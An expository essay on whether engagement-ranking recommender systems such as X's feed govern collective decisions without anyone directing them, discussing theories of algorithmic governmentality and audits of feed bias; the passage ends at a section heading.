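# Algorithmic governance without a controller: whether statistical systems steer collective decisions that nobody directs

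## What ranking systems do, and the argument that they govern

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user from a set too large to view in full. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and pick the films on a Netflix home page, the next song on Spotify and the profiles on Tinder. Their operators tune them to statistical targets, such as the chance that a user will click on an item or the minutes spent watching it. Some writers argue that these systems, together with search engines, scoring systems and chatbots, already govern part of what people think and do, although nobody intends the result. A few compare the danger to that of a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. The writer Modestino calls the diffuse version of this danger "Dumb Skynet", after the machine that turns on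 humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The early social networks mostly showed posts newest first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* traces the word "timeline" to this chronological feed, which the industry has since moved away from. Online shops adopted recommendation algorithms before social platforms did. Amazon put the first widely known large-scale recommender online in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Social platforms adopted the method in the 2010s, including Twitter in 2016. TikTok took it furthest, with a main page that depends far more on what a user has watched than on whom the user follows.

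### How a recommender fills a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, which gives an unusually clear view of a working system. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers, through about 35 sources that draw on models of users' interests and past interactions. Simple rules remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

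Next, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to respond to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, including liking, replying and reposting. The code lists taking a screenshot among the positive responses. The software weights the estimates by kind of response, combines them into a single score, and then adjusts it. By default, a reply by someone the user does not follow keeps about 56 per cent of its score. The program puts the highest-scoring posts at the top and inserts advertisements and account suggestions between posts.

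The platform logs each like, each reply and each post that the user scrolls past. Engineers retrain the model on those logs, so its later predictions depend partly on what the feed showed earlier. The newer version of its code that X released in January 2026 uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to make the predictions, but the sequence is much the same. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish forecasting how a user will react to a post from setting how much a reply should count relative to a like, which is a judgment that the platform makes.

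According to Narayanan, most major platforms predict how a user will react to an unseen post by looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. If a user has watched two videos of sheepdog trials to the end, the software can look up other people who finished the same videos and what else held their attention, without any concept of a sheepdog. Age, language and location help when a user is new, but behaviour soon outweighs them because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos and watching the rest for 20 seconds each, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

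Recommender systems are poor at predicting what any one person will engage with. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with slightly more than five in a hundred. The systems are much better in the aggregate. They are good at finding posts that will become widely popular and at matching obscure posts to the small groups of people who might like them. Narayanan attributes most of their power, and some of their danger, to this aggregate performance.

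Engagement means the behaviour that the software measures: clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. Companies mainly want advertising income and users who come back, but the software can't measure these at the moment it must choose between two posts. It can measure clicks, so engagement serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what the company wants. YouTube once ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, and in 2012 the company switched to another proxy, expected viewing time.

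Every real platform optimises for more than engagement, according to *Recommended Selves*, by the philosopher Brown (2026). In the simplified ranking rule it reproduces, predicted comments and shares raise a post's score, while signs of clickbait, a fake account or low-quality news lower it. A final step then breaks up runs of posts by the same author.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output changes the behaviour that becomes its next input. Suppose a user watches a third sheepdog video partly because it was at the top of the feed. The system records another completed view, and after retraining, its forecast for sheepdog videos is even higher. The people who make the videos look at their viewing figures and film more dogs. Engineers try to correct for some of this, for instance by accounting for the extra attention any post gets near the top of the screen.

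### Scores, prices, searches and chatbots

*Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) groups feeds with all other systems that decide, wholly or partly by machine, which data to present to a given person. A search engine, for example, retrieves the documents that contain at least one word of the query and sorts them by how well they are estimated to match it. Most readers are unlikely to see a page far down the list. The definition also covers software that screens job applications, where the items in the list are people.

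Other systems allocate opportunity more directly. Austria and Poland have used statistics about other people to estimate a jobseeker's risk of staying unemployed, and the resulting score can affect the help the jobseeker gets. Pricing software works similarly. An airline forecasts demand for each flight and raises or lowers the fare for the remaining seats, and the fare determines who travels that day.

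Chatbots fit less neatly because they compose text, while feeds order existing texts. Ionescu and colleagues include them by defining the output broadly enough to cover text that isn't in any existing document. When a person asks a chatbot about a vaccine or a candidate, a statistical model selects which facts the person receives.

The reach of these systems is easier to establish than their effects. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026) puts the number of social media users at 5.81 billion, about 70 per cent of humanity. We Are Social, the agency that publishes the series with Meltwater, warns that "user identities" may not correspond to unique individuals, so the number of people is probably somewhat lower. Facebook and Instagram each have more than 3 billion users, according to *Meta still has the widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga,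 2026) reports that 3.64 billion people used at least one app belonging to Meta, which owns both, on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But that total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which mainly carry private messages, so it overstates the audience for ranked feeds.

Internet users in Türkiye spend 26 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media, according to *Türkiye’de sosyal medya kullanımı haftada 26 saati geçti* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. TRT Haber also cites the Digital 2027 report's worldwide total of 3.24 billion people who use AI tools each month. Meltwater reports in its own headline that one person in three uses generative AI, which would be nearer 2.8 billion, so the two numbers may measure slightly different things. Both are well above the 2.42 billion that We Are Social gave in April 2026.

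### What "algorithmic governance" means

Saying that such systems govern means using the word in a wide sense. Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, define governance as rule-based coordination between actors. Governance can be unintentional, unlike regulation, which is a deliberate attempt to change behaviour for a stated end. It also requires some stability, because people can only adjust to a rule if they can form expectations about it. Algorithmic governance is then the ordering of social behaviour by automated, data-driven rules, whether a state or a company runs them.

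YouTube's ContentID compares uploads with a register of copyrighted works. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, diverts its earnings to the rights holder or lets it stand, generally without human review. Copyright holders set those terms on purpose, but a ranking rule can order behaviour just as firmly when nobody intended the result. For example, creators learn what length of video ranks well and cut their work to fit. The wide definition covers both cases, while the argument about systems without a controller concerns unplanned order. Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns describe a related idea, "algorithmic governmentality", in which government works through correlations in data and bypasses people's reasons.

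Algorithmic governance is a different subject from the governance of AI, despite the similar name. Latzer and Just (2020), in *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet*, distinguish governance *by* algorithms, which is how software shapes social order, from governance *of* algorithms, which is how people control software through laws, standards and company policy. An example of governance of algorithms is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling.

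Propaganda also differs from algorithmic governance in that somebody has a message and wants an audience to believe it. Propagandists use feeds, which may spread their work widely, but the ranking would go on without them, and it can produce results that look designed when no one designed them. Narayanan gives the example of web advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. These are more likely to result from low click rates than from a malicious advertiser. So few people click on any advertisement that a picture that draws even one viewer in a thousand, out of morbid curiosity, counts as a success, and the software shows it more. Advertisers noticed this and now supply such pictures deliberately.

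### The argument

The case for an unintended government by ranking systems has four premises.

1. Ranking systems influence what very many people see, think and do.
2. The direction of that influence comes from optimisation and feedback, not from anyone's choice.
3. The influences add up to effects on collective decisions.
4. Nobody effectively controls the result.

If all four hold, a system that nobody directs helps govern society, alongside parliaments, courts and employers.

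Premise 1 combines the claim that a feed determines what its user sees there with the claim that it affects what the user thinks or does. The first is true almost by definition, but the second does not follow from it. Brown makes a strong version of the second claim, that recommenders on social media influence which communities users join, what they feel, what they come to believe and how they behave.

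Premise 2 is compatible with people inside the companies making choices, such as somebody at X deciding how much a reply counts relative to a like. The claim is that the resulting drift in what millions of people read and write follows from the target, the data and the responses, and that nobody chose that drift. The argument also doesn't require the software to be an agent, which in the usual technical sense represents goals and chooses actions by their expected results. It requires only an optimisation process, which is anything that repeatedly selects for a quantity, whether or not it represents a goal.

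Premise 3 extends the argument from individuals to collective outcomes. A feed could shift many people slightly without changing an election, a market or a social norm, if the shifts went in different directions and cancelled out. The argument holds only if the shifts go in the same direction, or if some institution, such as a close election, turns small shifts into a large outcome.

Premise 4 depends heavily on the word "effectively", because a controller could be a person or body that intends what a system does, foresees it, can change it, or must answer for it. Someone may meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, an engineer may be able to change a ranking weight without knowing how that will affect political argument in Brazil. Narayanan says it is debatable how much control engineers have over such effects, and thinks they have very little.

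The comparison with superintelligence does not follow from these four premises. Road traffic also falls into patterns that no one planned (a new road can even slow a whole network down), and nobody lists traffic jams among the threats to human control of the future. To reach the stronger conclusion the argument needs a premise about size and permanence:

5. The effects are large and hard to reverse.

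A society can usually repair a bad outcome it notices if its voters, journalists and officials still have the judgment and power to act. Premise 5 would be most alarming if ranking systems eroded those capacities. That would be an example of what writers on AI call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions in small steps, without a takeover.

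## Theories of government by statistics

The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the word "governmentality" for the reasoning and techniques by which some people direct the conduct of others. Governing in this sense includes arranging the choices open to people as well as giving orders, so it could cover a feed. Teachers, doctors and insurers govern in this way, as do ministers. In *The end(s) of critique*, the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy (2013) adds search engines and social networks.

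Thomas Berns, a political philosopher in Brussels, argues that statistics let officials and companies govern while seeming only to record facts. He set out this thesis in his book *Gouverner sans gouverner* ("governing without governing", 2009) and explains it in an Ouishare interview, *Govern by numbers to rule better*. He traces the practice to the first censuses, at the end of the Renaissance. Their advocates wanted registers for administration, but they also hoped that counting people would improve morals inside the home, where the law could hardly reach. An official who acts on a register appears merely to follow the facts rather than tell people what to do, as a law does. Berns says Amazon works in a similar way. It recommends books based on what a customer has read, without ordering anyone to buy them, so the customer seems to choose freely. Berns concludes that people have never been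 governed so much, but he supports this claim about quantity with examples rather than measurements.

### Three stages and a statistical double

*Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) extends this thesis to big data. Rouvroy and Berns use "algorithmic governmentality" to mean the large-scale, automated collection and analysis of data to model, anticipate and affect what people might do. They divide the process into three stages, which overlap in practice.

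Government by statistics starts with data collection. Governments, companies and researchers store data by default, often before they know what they will use it for. Most of it is traces that people leave behind, and a single purchase or journey seems too trivial to keep secret. People's consent is therefore weak, but the data is also not taken by theft that they could resist.

Next, software searches the stored data for correlations. Traditional statisticians gathered data to test a hypothesis, whereas data mining produces hypotheses from the data. The patterns then look like facts found in the world, free of anyone's opinion. Rouvroy and Berns accept the use of correlations, but object when people forget that correlation differs from causation or make serious decisions about someone based on correlations alone.

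In the last stage an organisation matches a person to a profile and acts on the forecast. Lenders, insurers, hospitals and online shops all do this, usually by changing something in the person's surroundings, such as a price, rather than acting on the person directly. Rouvroy and Berns describe a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa, finds a fare of €180, checks some rival sites and returns within half an hour. The fare has gone up by €50 because the website has classed the traveller as captive, though from a different computer it is €180 again. In their story the increase works as an alarm that makes the traveller buy by reflex, without any argument or prohibition. They don't name the airline or report a study of its fares, so the story only illustrates the mechanism.

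The website deals with a bundle of correlations, which Rouvroy and Berns call the traveller's statistical "double". Their main concern is that this double is too remote from the person for the two to have any relationship; they worry less that it invades privacy. Older forms of power gave people an idea of themselves that they could use to answer back. Confession taught believers to examine their desires, and the law taught citizens to expect equal treatment. Even someone whom officials compared with the average could point out how she differed from it. But nobody protests as a captive traveller, because hardly anyone thinks of herself as one.

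This leads to their most abstract claim, that algorithmic governmentality targets relations and not subjects. A data point can record a link, for instance between a bank card, a shop and an hour of the day, without any information about the cardholder's mind. Data mining finds links among those links. The resulting action changes another link, such as the one between a traveller and a fare. Nobody needs to understand the traveller or change the traveller's character.

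Rouvroy and Berns take from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon the idea that people become who they are through relations with what differs from them. If software tailors each person's surroundings to their past, it removes encounters with things that don't match that past. Rouvroy and Berns therefore expect little from individual data rights and more from what they call "the common", the places where unlike people have to address one another. This step assumes that personalisation is close to complete. They defend it with philosophy and offer no evidence on how varied the material people see online is.

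### Data behaviourism and pre-emption

Rouvroy calls the way of knowing behind government by statistics "data behaviourism", which means forecasting what people will want or do from data alone, without considering their motives or their own accounts. A benefits office with a fraud score, for example, need not ask a claimant why money arrived in her account last month. Rouvroy deliberately sets aside whether such forecasts are accurate, because she wants to know what people stop doing once they rely on them. That is reasonable for a study of judgment and criticism, but it means her work can't establish how strongly these systems influence anyone.

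The matching form of power is pre-emption. Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, defines it as ensuring that something merely possible either certainly happens or cannot happen. By contrast, when the law sets a speed limit and attaches a fine, a driver can still speed, face the consequences and explain to a judge that a sick child was in the car. Pre-emption makes disobedience impossible, so it needs no judge or penalty. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, gives the non-statistical example of an ignition lock that keeps a car from starting until everyone has fastened a seat belt. Rouvroy defends the slowness of courts because delay gives people time to contest a norm and explain themselves.

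Rouvroy and Berns are inconsistent about how far pre-emption goes. In one passage they write that it makes disobedience less probable, and in another that it seems to make disobedience impossible. The difference matters for any argument about feeds. A bank that refuses a loan makes default on that loan impossible. A feed has similar power only over the posts it leaves out, since nobody can respond to a post they never see. It can't compel anyone to read the posts it shows, and only changes how likely people are to read and respond to them. Pre-emption therefore describes lenders, insurers and border checks better than it describes feeds.

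### High-tech modernism, algocracy and hypernudge

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade describe much the same systems without concluding that power now bypasses the person altogether. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), they compare algorithms with older institutions, starting from James Scott's account of "high modernism", in which officials simplified societies so that they could manage them, for instance by imposing surnames to tax people. Machine learning also sorts people into categories, but it adjusts continually to their behaviour, somewhat as a market does. Netflix assigns each viewer to one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities", and the viewer's next choices can change the assignment.

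On this account, people lose the chance to respond to how they are classified. Those who know how an office has labelled them can accept the label or fight it, and officials sometimes revise it in response. An algorithm can reclassify people repeatedly without their knowledge. Farrell and Fourcade call the result "high-tech modernism", and they insist that there is still a hierarchy behind it, because companies choose the "objective function", the weighted set of goals that the software maximises.

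The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" as a neutral name for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain what people do. Prices do this in a market, and laws and regulations do it in a bureaucracy. The word doesn't refer to machines seizing power. Danaher's worry is about legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to coerce people. The argument runs as follows:

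- Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
- Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
- Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of the decisions.

Amazon's warehouses illustrate the second step. Software places each item wherever a shelf has room, so a novel may lie beside a kettle. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. A public authority could try to build systems that people understand better, but Danaher sees obstacles. Trade secrets protect many programs, the rules a program learns from data can baffle even its programmers, and useful results often come from many programs working together.

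Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, since a program that catches tax evaders helps pay for public services and may be less biased than an inspector. He answers the objection that the programmers are the real rulers by arguing that they may not understand the systems either, and that handing authority to a small group of experts would be no more legitimate.

Yeung builds on the "nudge", a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or greatly altering the incentives, such as putting the salad in front of the lasagne. A "hypernudge" is a nudge that software keeps revising for each person. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver misses a turning, it works out another from the car's new position and the current traffic. The driver is free to ignore it, but Yeung still considers the technique extraordinarily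 powerful, partly because a company such as Facebook can apply it to millions of people at once. Of these accounts, hers fits least well with the idea of rule without a ruler, because a hypernudge has a "choice architect" whose preferences it serves.

### One loan application, four accounts

Credit scoring illustrates the disagreements. Farrell and Fourcade recount that until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged applicants by race, sex or marital status, and "redlined" poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods. When the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Some newer models use much weaker signals, including the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Suppose a woman applies for a loan through an app, and the lender's model rejects her application largely because people with run-down phone batteries have tended not to repay.

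For Rouvroy and Berns, the lender has dealt only with the borrower's statistical double. She can't explain that she works nights and has nowhere to charge her phone, and the refusal prevents a default that might never have happened. Insurance scores trouble Rouvroy and Berns even more. In *The Digital Regime of Truth*, Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016) imagine a life insurer that searches online forums for victims of domestic violence and uses what it finds to set their premiums or refuse them cover. Each customer would then pay for her own risk. Rouvroy and Berns argue that such exact pricing destroys the idea of insurance, which is to share misfortune.

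Farrell and Fourcade would compare the refusal to redlining. Redlining was openly racist, but anyone could see it on a map, and residents of a redlined district had a shared grievance. People with run-down batteries don't know that they form a group. A score can also preserve racial disparities while making them harder to detect.

Danaher's argument concerns public bodies with powers of coercion, so it doesn't strictly apply to a private lender. It would apply if a tax office used a similar model to choose whom to audit. In Danaher's view, taxpayers would need to be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the result, and telling them that the program finds likely evaders would not be enough.

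Yeung distinguishes automated decisions, such as those of the payday lender Wonga, from hypernudges, which guide a person who still makes the decision. She would therefore count the refusal as an automated decision. The app would be hypernudging if it suggested a smaller loan at the hour when this customer usually says yes.

The four accounts differ on what is wrong, so a reform that addresses one may do nothing for another. Publishing the lender's model and explaining every refusal would answer much of Danaher's complaint if the lender were a public body. It would also help with Farrell and Fourcade's, though owners of run-down phones might still struggle to organise. It would do little to address Rouvroy's objection, because the lender would still be acting on a correlation without hearing the applicant, and she thinks that transparency tools keep people inside the same system. Yeung also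 doubts that notice and consent can make personalised steering legitimate.

### Whether government by statistics has norms

Rouvroy and Berns call algorithmic governmentality "a-normative" because profiling compares a person with a shifting set of correlations, whereas older statistics used a general rule or an average. They do not claim that no standard of good or bad behaviour lies behind it, as the word literally suggests, so their account does not describe rule without a ruler in the fullest sense. They deny that the technology arises independently of human intentions, and note that even highly autonomous machines reflect their designers' expectations.

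Even so, anyone who builds a scoring model has to choose a target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. A lender might choose full repayment, which favours careful borrowers. If it chose profit instead, the model might give higher scores to people who pay late and run up fees. Either way, the lender has set a standard for good and bad applicants, and it must also decide how much risk to accept. Yeung's *Algorithmic regulation* includes a "pre-specified goal" in its definition of such systems. Rouvroy and Berns themselves mention that systems against fraud or terrorism are meant to miss no real case, however many innocent people they flag, which requires somebody to judge which errors matter.

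Some software works without a target variable and groups people who resemble one another. The claim holds for this software only until someone uses the groups, because a lender, for example, still has to decide which groups should get loans.

Rouvroy's 2016 position is easier to defend. She writes that algorithms don't "govern", because they have no political programme. They optimise the existing state of affairs, whether or not it is fair. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, a hiring model that learns from past careers will favour men and make an old prejudice look like an objective finding. Boston used an app that collected location data from residents' phones to find potholes. Poorer districts had fewer smartphones, so they got fewer repairs. Norms can therefore enter through the data as well as through the target. Often nobody has to state these norms in public and defend them, which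 brings Rouvroy close to Farrell and Fourcade's point about hidden hierarchy. People do choose the targets, even if they don't choose everything that follows from them, and this weakens the argument that nobody steers.

### Bureaucracy as an algorithm

Aradau and Blanke (2022), in *Algorithmic Reason*, regard algorithmic governance as distinctive but criticise accounts, including those of Rouvroy, Berns and Danaher, that present it as a dramatic break with the past. The sociologist James Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, goes further and argues that bureaucracies have always been algorithms. In his account, officials apply fixed rules to the facts of a case to reach a decision, and automation merely removes the officials and the paper. He 

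describes "an eye for an eye" as an algorithm for justice, and a ruler who lowers taxes after a riot as operating a feedback loop. He argues that the critics blame computers for the faults of the social system that uses them.

Hughes also expects automation to make some decisions fairer. When one company's software picked candidates from a database of 50,000 applicants, it chose 26 per cent more African Americans and Hispanics than human recruiters did. Hughes concedes that sentencing software has done less well, because it learns from the records of a racist society. He also calls the citizen score that China was reportedly building at the time "horrifying in its comprehensiveness", and adds that all its elements already existed piecemeal in the West.

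Hughes's remedy is to automate democratic oversight as well. Citizens could practise "sousveillance", or watching the powerful from below. Kenyans have used the app Ushahidi to report election violence and fraud. Helsinki publishes its council's decisions in a form that lets another app alert residents to the ones that concern them. A chatbot helped drivers in London and New York overturn 160,000 parking tickets. Hughes eventually wants citizens to connect their brains to machines so they can keep up, a proposal far more speculative than the rest.

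The comparison with bureaucracy is a useful check on claims of novelty, since a clerk with a rulebook can ignore explanations as completely as any program. But a claimant can read the rulebook and appeal to its wording, which is impossible with a model that has learned to weigh thousands of signals. Danaher's argument depends on this difference. Hughes acknowledges that his democratic tools require people to be free already to investigate, publish, organise and vote. The tools could strengthen existing public control, but they would do much less against a company or government that can refuse to disclose how its systems work.

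## How engagement ranking acquires a direction nobody chose

Even when a company chooses the target its feed optimizes, the direction the feed leans may depend on how millions of users respond (premise 2). The arithmetic of feed ranking shows how this could happen.

### The scoring rule

Before any adjustments, the score that a feed such as X's gives a post is a weighted sum of the predicted responses:

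score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

X gives this rule in the notes to its published code. Suppose a simpler feed counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. It has to rank a post that the user would probably agree with against one that would annoy her.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
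|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.10 | 0.01 | (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20 |
| Irritating | 0.03 | 0.05 | (1 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.53 |

The irritating post ranks first, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Nobody in this example prefers irritating posts. An engineer gave replies a high weight, perhaps because writing one takes more effort than liking a post, and the user replies to tell a stranger that he is wrong. With these probabilities, the irritating post ranks first whenever a reply counts for more than 1.75 times as much as a like, so the weight doesn't have to be extreme.

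The probabilities are fictional, but the ratio of the weights is realistic. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the code X published in August 2026 gave a like 0.5 points, a reply about 5, and copying a post's link to share it about 20. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, adds that the weights partly make up for how rare an action is, so a weight of 5 doesn't mean the company values a reply ten times as much as a like.

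Real formulas also subtract points. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's reading of the public code, lists the August weight for a click on "not interested" as −43.2. With X's weights for likes and replies, the agreeable fictional post would score 0.10 and the irritating one 0.265. If the irritating post were also 0.4 percentage points more likely to draw a "not interested" click, the agreeable one would rank higher again. The order can therefore depend on small differences in how often people press a rarely used button, and the list of weights doesn't show those differences.

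The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that in ranking models generally, the data matter much more than the code, because the data contain the patterns in users' behaviour. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) made a similar complaint about the code X released in January 2026. To find out which way a feed leans, someone has to compare what it shows with what it could have shown.

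### Two audits of Twitter and X

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order.

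The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier and more partisan. They expressed more anger by 0.47 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread, and by 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and readers said the tweets left them feeling somewhat worse about those opponents. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, as well as more happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since companies test their algorithms partly on whether users come back.

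For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.06 standard deviations above the chronological one, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The differences are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, but the results suggest that the algorithm ranked political tweets by something other than users' considered wishes.

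In August 2026, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published a broader audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, which tested whether the feed favours the values its users say they hold. They recruited 715 Americans who were active on X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected each participant's "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they have chosen. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed.

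The main analysis measured which posts the "For You" feed promoted, counting only posts from followed accounts. Otherwise, a difference could come from strangers' posts or from users' choices about whom to follow. For each participant, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare the order of the person's stated values with the order of the values in the posts. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

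People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The correlation between their values and what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. The feed tended to draw on posts that suited the user and promote the ones that suited her less.

The algorithm most strongly promoted values that Schwartz groups as "conservation", meaning conformity to rules, security and tradition. Posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for people everywhere moved down, as did posts about nature. Someone who values caring highly and tradition little would therefore get a feed tilted against her values. Participants noticed only part of this, and on average thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

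Democrats fared worse than Republicans. To find out why, Epstein and colleagues examined what people did in the 24 hours after the feeds were saved. The table gives the average correlation between users' stated values and the values in each group of posts.

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted by the algorithm | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liked by the user | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.408 | 0.284 |
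| Replied to by the user | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, its ranking system gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore propose a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, which leads the system to show them more such posts. In *Ranking for engagement*, the economists Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio modelled a loop of this general kind between users' behaviour and a post's visibility. In their theoretical model, giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation.

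The evidence that replies drive the tilt on X is thin. In the 24 hours, 149 people made 961 likes, reposts and replies, of which only about 65 (6.8 per cent) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. They also found that the posts drawing the most engagement across the platform leaned towards Republicans' values. A model that learns from everybody could therefore favour those posts in a Democrat's feed even if the Democrat never replied to anything, which might explain the party gap.

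Their preregistered replication supports a narrower conclusion than the headline result. The correlation with promoted posts was again clearly negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04), so only the mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties held up. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news item about the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are likelier to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of replies, but users were likelier to like and repost content they agreed with.

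Another difficulty for premise 2 is that an outside audit records what the feed shows, so auditors can't tell an accidental tilt from a deliberate one. In the 2024 data, X promoted posts about order and tradition, and somebody at the company could in principle have wanted that. The scoring rule is enough to produce such a tilt without anyone planning it, and the pattern of likes and replies fits that explanation, but this doesn't prove that nobody intervened. Epstein and colleagues also didn't measure irritation, so their result gives less support to the specific explanation about annoying posts than to the general claim that what people engage with differs from what they value.

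### Selection among the people who post

People who post also respond to ranking, though the discussion so far has assumed that the feed only reorders a fixed supply of posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". It gives some messages more reach, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone.

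Suppose a local reporter posts a careful account of a planning dispute, and the next day a jibe at the council leader that reaches twenty times as many people. The difference in reach may lead her to write more jibes, even if she knows nothing about the ranking weights. If she refuses, a rival who enjoys writing them may gain the followers instead, so the supply of posts can change even if no individual writer does. The jibes also reach a neighbour who reads her posts in chronological order and someone with no account who sees them quoted in the newspaper.

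Clementson thinks this helps explain why research on feeds looks contradictory. Changing people's Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 American election had no measurable effect on several political attitudes, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find a shift. In experiments like these, both groups read posts by the same writers. If ranking has changed what those writers produce, both groups see the result, so comparing the groups won't reveal the change.

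Milli and colleagues recognise the same problem in their audit. The people whose tweets appeared in their chronological baseline may already have been writing for the algorithm, and users may have discovered those accounts through it. The long-run effect could be larger than the one they measured, though they also acknowledge that the short-term changes in how readers felt might fade.

There is decent evidence that people learn from the rewards. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research in which users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts get positive feedback even when they are inaccurate, and sharing such posts can become a habit. Some posters also study the ranking rule itself. Within about a week of X's August release, *Business Insider* and the trade site Social Media Today had turned the weights into advice on what to post.

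Mick reports that in November 2026 X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that, according to the company's notes, predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer count towards its ranking. He couldn't confirm that this penalty was live, because one switch is missing from the public code. If the penalty is live, X is trying to discourage behaviour that its own weights encouraged, and posters will presumably look for bait that the labels miss.

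*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* provides more direct evidence that the supply of posts can change. In its experiment, a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic, which shows that what people read affects what they write, at least for a while. It doesn't show that they were posting to gain reach, because the extension didn't change the rewards for posting.

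Politicians fit Clementson's argument less well. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about guns, abortion, race and other divisive subjects drew far more engagement than tweets about the economy, health care or education. The candidates nevertheless talked mostly about the subjects voters care about, and those who gained most from divisive topics were no more likely to raise them.

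Ramaswamy and Bailey attribute this restraint partly to diminishing returns, since each further tweet on a divisive subject brings in less engagement. They also suggest that candidates have to answer to voters. YouTubers and anonymous accounts don't, and they may depend on reach for income, so the result may not apply to them. The result also covers only the choice of topics, and a candidate could keep talking about health care but in an angrier tone. Still, selection apparently did not operate on the choice of issues in Congress, where one would expect it to matter for public life.

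Ranking can plausibly select among some producers, and the individual steps have some support, but that it does so across a whole platform is a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to track all of a platform's output through a change in its ranking weights, ideally alongside a similar platform that made no change. They would also have to separate the effect of ranking from that of ordinary popularity, because a writer on a purely chronological feed can count likes too.

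### Whether engagement shows what people want

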